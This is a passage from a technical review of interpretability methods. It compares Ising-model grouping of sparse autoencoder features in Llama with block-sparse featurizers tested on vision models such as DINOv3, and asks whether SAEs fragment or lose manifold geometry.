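Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features fire together. They set σᵢ to 1 if feature i is on and to −1 if it is off, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

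p(σ) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + Σ hᵢσᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ accounts for any remaining direct dependence between features i and j. This distinguishes direct dependence from cases where two features fire together only because both are coupled to a third.

The signs of the couplings indicate the regime. In capture, features fire together, so most couplings are positive. In shattering, when one feature fires, the others don't, so most are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of both. Because the signs differ between regimes, Bhalla and colleagues group features by the absolute size of their couplings, then check whether each group's codes vary in only a few dimensions.

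On the artificial shapes, this recovered the correct groups without labels. On Llama, the researchers first ran a small test comparing five measures of similarity on only nine features, the three most relevant to each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability of firing together separated the concepts best, while the cosine between atoms and the correlation between activations failed to separate them.

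They then applied the method to a whole BatchTopK SAE and found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. They also found a group they had not looked for, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

Negative couplings are hard to detect for rare features. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in 1,000, they coincide on about one token in a million, so finding no coincidences in a million tokens is almost no evidence that they exclude each other. In the artificial data, each shape appears in a twelfth of the samples. If seven features split one shape between them, each would fire on about 1.2% of samples, and any two would coincide about 140 times in a million samples if they were independent. The method may therefore find shattered concepts less reliably in text than in the artificial data. Bhalla and colleagues call such regrouping a workaround,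 because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

### Blocks of atoms

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, change the dictionary itself. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the atoms into blocks of b atoms each and penalize the number of active blocks:

minimize ½‖x − Σ s_g A_g‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

Here A_g contains the atoms of block g, and s_g is the list of their b weights. Once a block is active, using all its atoms counts as no less sparse than using one. Standard sparse coding is the case b = 1.

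The encoder uses the length of s_g to determine whether a block is active, and rotating the atoms within the block doesn't change this length. The encoder also has no ReLU, so weights can be negative. A block with two orthogonal atoms therefore represents the circle exactly. The length of s_g is 1 all the way around, and its direction gives the position. One block covers the whole range, which single non-negative atoms would have to divide among themselves.

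Fel and colleagues tested three versions. Two keep a fixed number of the longest blocks, and one of these also makes the atoms within a block orthogonal. The third shortens every block by a fixed amount and removes those that reach zero.

On artificial sums of manifolds, they measured how much of each manifold's contribution a single block could reconstruct.

| Method | Variance recovered per manifold |
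|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.99 |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE, another method with multidimensional features | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | About 0.53 |
| MFA, which assigns each sample to one region | 0.38 |

Replacing SMixAE's ReLU with signed weights and selecting whole blocks raised its score to 0.85. This is good evidence that the grouping matters, since the rest of the method stayed the same. But the artificial data follow exactly the model that block-sparse featurizers assume, so the results don't show that real activations have this structure.

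MFA scores low for a different reason, which is that it reconstructs a sample as a weighted average of regions and so can't represent the sum of two concepts. According to Bhalla and colleagues, SpaDE has a related problem because it interpolates between landmark points. If activations combine a day with a temperature, each landmark stands for one combination. Seven days and ten temperatures would take 70 landmarks, but only 17 atoms if each day and each temperature had its own atom. SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations.

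### Blocks in vision models

For real activations, Fel and colleagues mainly used DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. Nobody knows its true concepts, so they compared methods by how many bits each needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The total includes the bits for the list of active blocks, their weights and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

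Listing the active blocks takes fewer bits than listing the active atoms. With 8,192 blocks of three atoms and 16 active blocks, the list takes about 164 bits. Choosing the same 48 atoms individually from 24,576 would take about 497. The description must also include the weights, so larger blocks eventually become wasteful. Blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest descriptions, which were shorter than the SAE's for every dictionary size and sparsity level that Fel and colleagues tried.

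Blocks also changed where features fire in an image. Activation maps were about five times smoother with 64 active blocks of four atoms than with 64 active single atoms. In one example, an SAE feature covers a rabbit's face, while a block covers the face and also distinguishes the nose from the eyes by the direction of its weights. A feature that covers more of a concept's range can stay active as the details change from patch to patch. However, part of the difference may come from the blocks having four times as many active weights.

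Fel and colleagues report that DINOv3's concepts have two to four dimensions on average, even when each block has 16 atoms. They measured the number of dimensions by the stable rank, which divides the total variance of a block's weights by the variance in its strongest direction. The stable rank can be much lower than the number of dimensions in use. For example, a block with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.2 in each of the other 15 uses 16 dimensions but has a stable rank of 4.

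Their own analysis of curves is an example. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that each detect curves of one orientation, and SAE features divide the orientations even more finely. A single 16-atom block stayed active for all of them. As the curve turned through 360°, the block's output followed a sum of waves:

| Wave | Repeats every | Share of the block's variance |
|---|---|---|
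| First | 360° | 59% |
| Second | 180° | 18% |
| Third | 120° | 12% |

These three waves alone need six dimensions, because each has a sine and a cosine. If each wave's variance splits evenly between the two, the strongest direction has 29.5% of the total variance and the stable rank is only about 3.4. The average of two to four is therefore better read as a lower estimate.

Any closed curve can be written as a sum of waves, as with the ring of pixels in natural image patches, so finding waves is not surprising by itself. It is more informative that the first three waves account for 89% of the variance and that one block covers every orientation. Together, these findings suggest that the separate curve detectors are local readings of one shared representation.

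Fel and colleagues ran a more independent test with computer-generated scenes. They rendered 12 objects while moving the sun, and searched for blocks that followed the light across all of them. One block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another tracked the shadows. The first matched the known brightness at every height of the sun, so its range corresponds to a physical quantity. Because the researchers chose both blocks for their relation to the lighting, the example doesn't show how common such blocks are.

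It is unclear whether blocks would solve the problem in language models. Fel and colleagues expect that blocks applied directly to language or video would not fit the structure of those data, where features may depend on order in time. The clearest evidence of dilution comes from Llama, a language model, while the clearest evidence for blocks comes from vision models, so neither study shows that blocks would reduce the dilution in Llama.

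### Whether tiling loses anything

Defenders of SAEs can reply that an SAE still preserves a manifold when it tiles it. If the reconstruction error is at most ε for each of two activations, the distance between their reconstructions differs from the true distance by at most 2ε, so activations more than 2ε apart must have different codes. Fel, Kowal and Byun accept in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that SAEs fragment the geometry more than they lose it.

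Bhalla and colleagues found some support for this in Llama. Different SAEs had quite different atoms, but their codes for points on the same manifold were arranged similarly. On the circle, rotating all the atoms by the same angle doesn't change the error, so two SAEs can divide the circle in different places and describe it equally well. This could partly explain why SAEs trained from different starting points return different features.

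But the guarantee is limited by how accurate the reconstruction is. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance could completely miss a concept that accounts for less than 15%. Some agreement between SAEs is also expected, because accurate reconstructions of the same activations must resemble each other.

Even a perfectly preserved circle can be hard to use. Strengthening the atom opposite the current point first moves the activation through the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason changing a single SAE feature often has unreliable effects. Following the manifold instead changed Llama's answers smoothly.

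Some parts of the network may nevertheless use local features. Suppose again that 50 attributes describe 1,000 animals. A part that recalls facts about elephants would use the elephant direction, while a part that predicts allergic reactions would use the direction for how furry the animal is. The animal features and the attribute features can each reconstruct the activation on their own, so adding both reconstructions would give twice the activation. Giving each set half the weight avoids this, but the part that uses only the elephant direction would then appear to depend half on the elephant atom and half on the 50 attributes.

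One part of the network might compare two temperatures on a continuous scale, while another responds only to temperatures below freezing. The first is simpler to describe with a shared set of features, and the second with a local feature. Both descriptions can reconstruct the activation equally well, so researchers would have to trace how later layers use it to tell which one applies.
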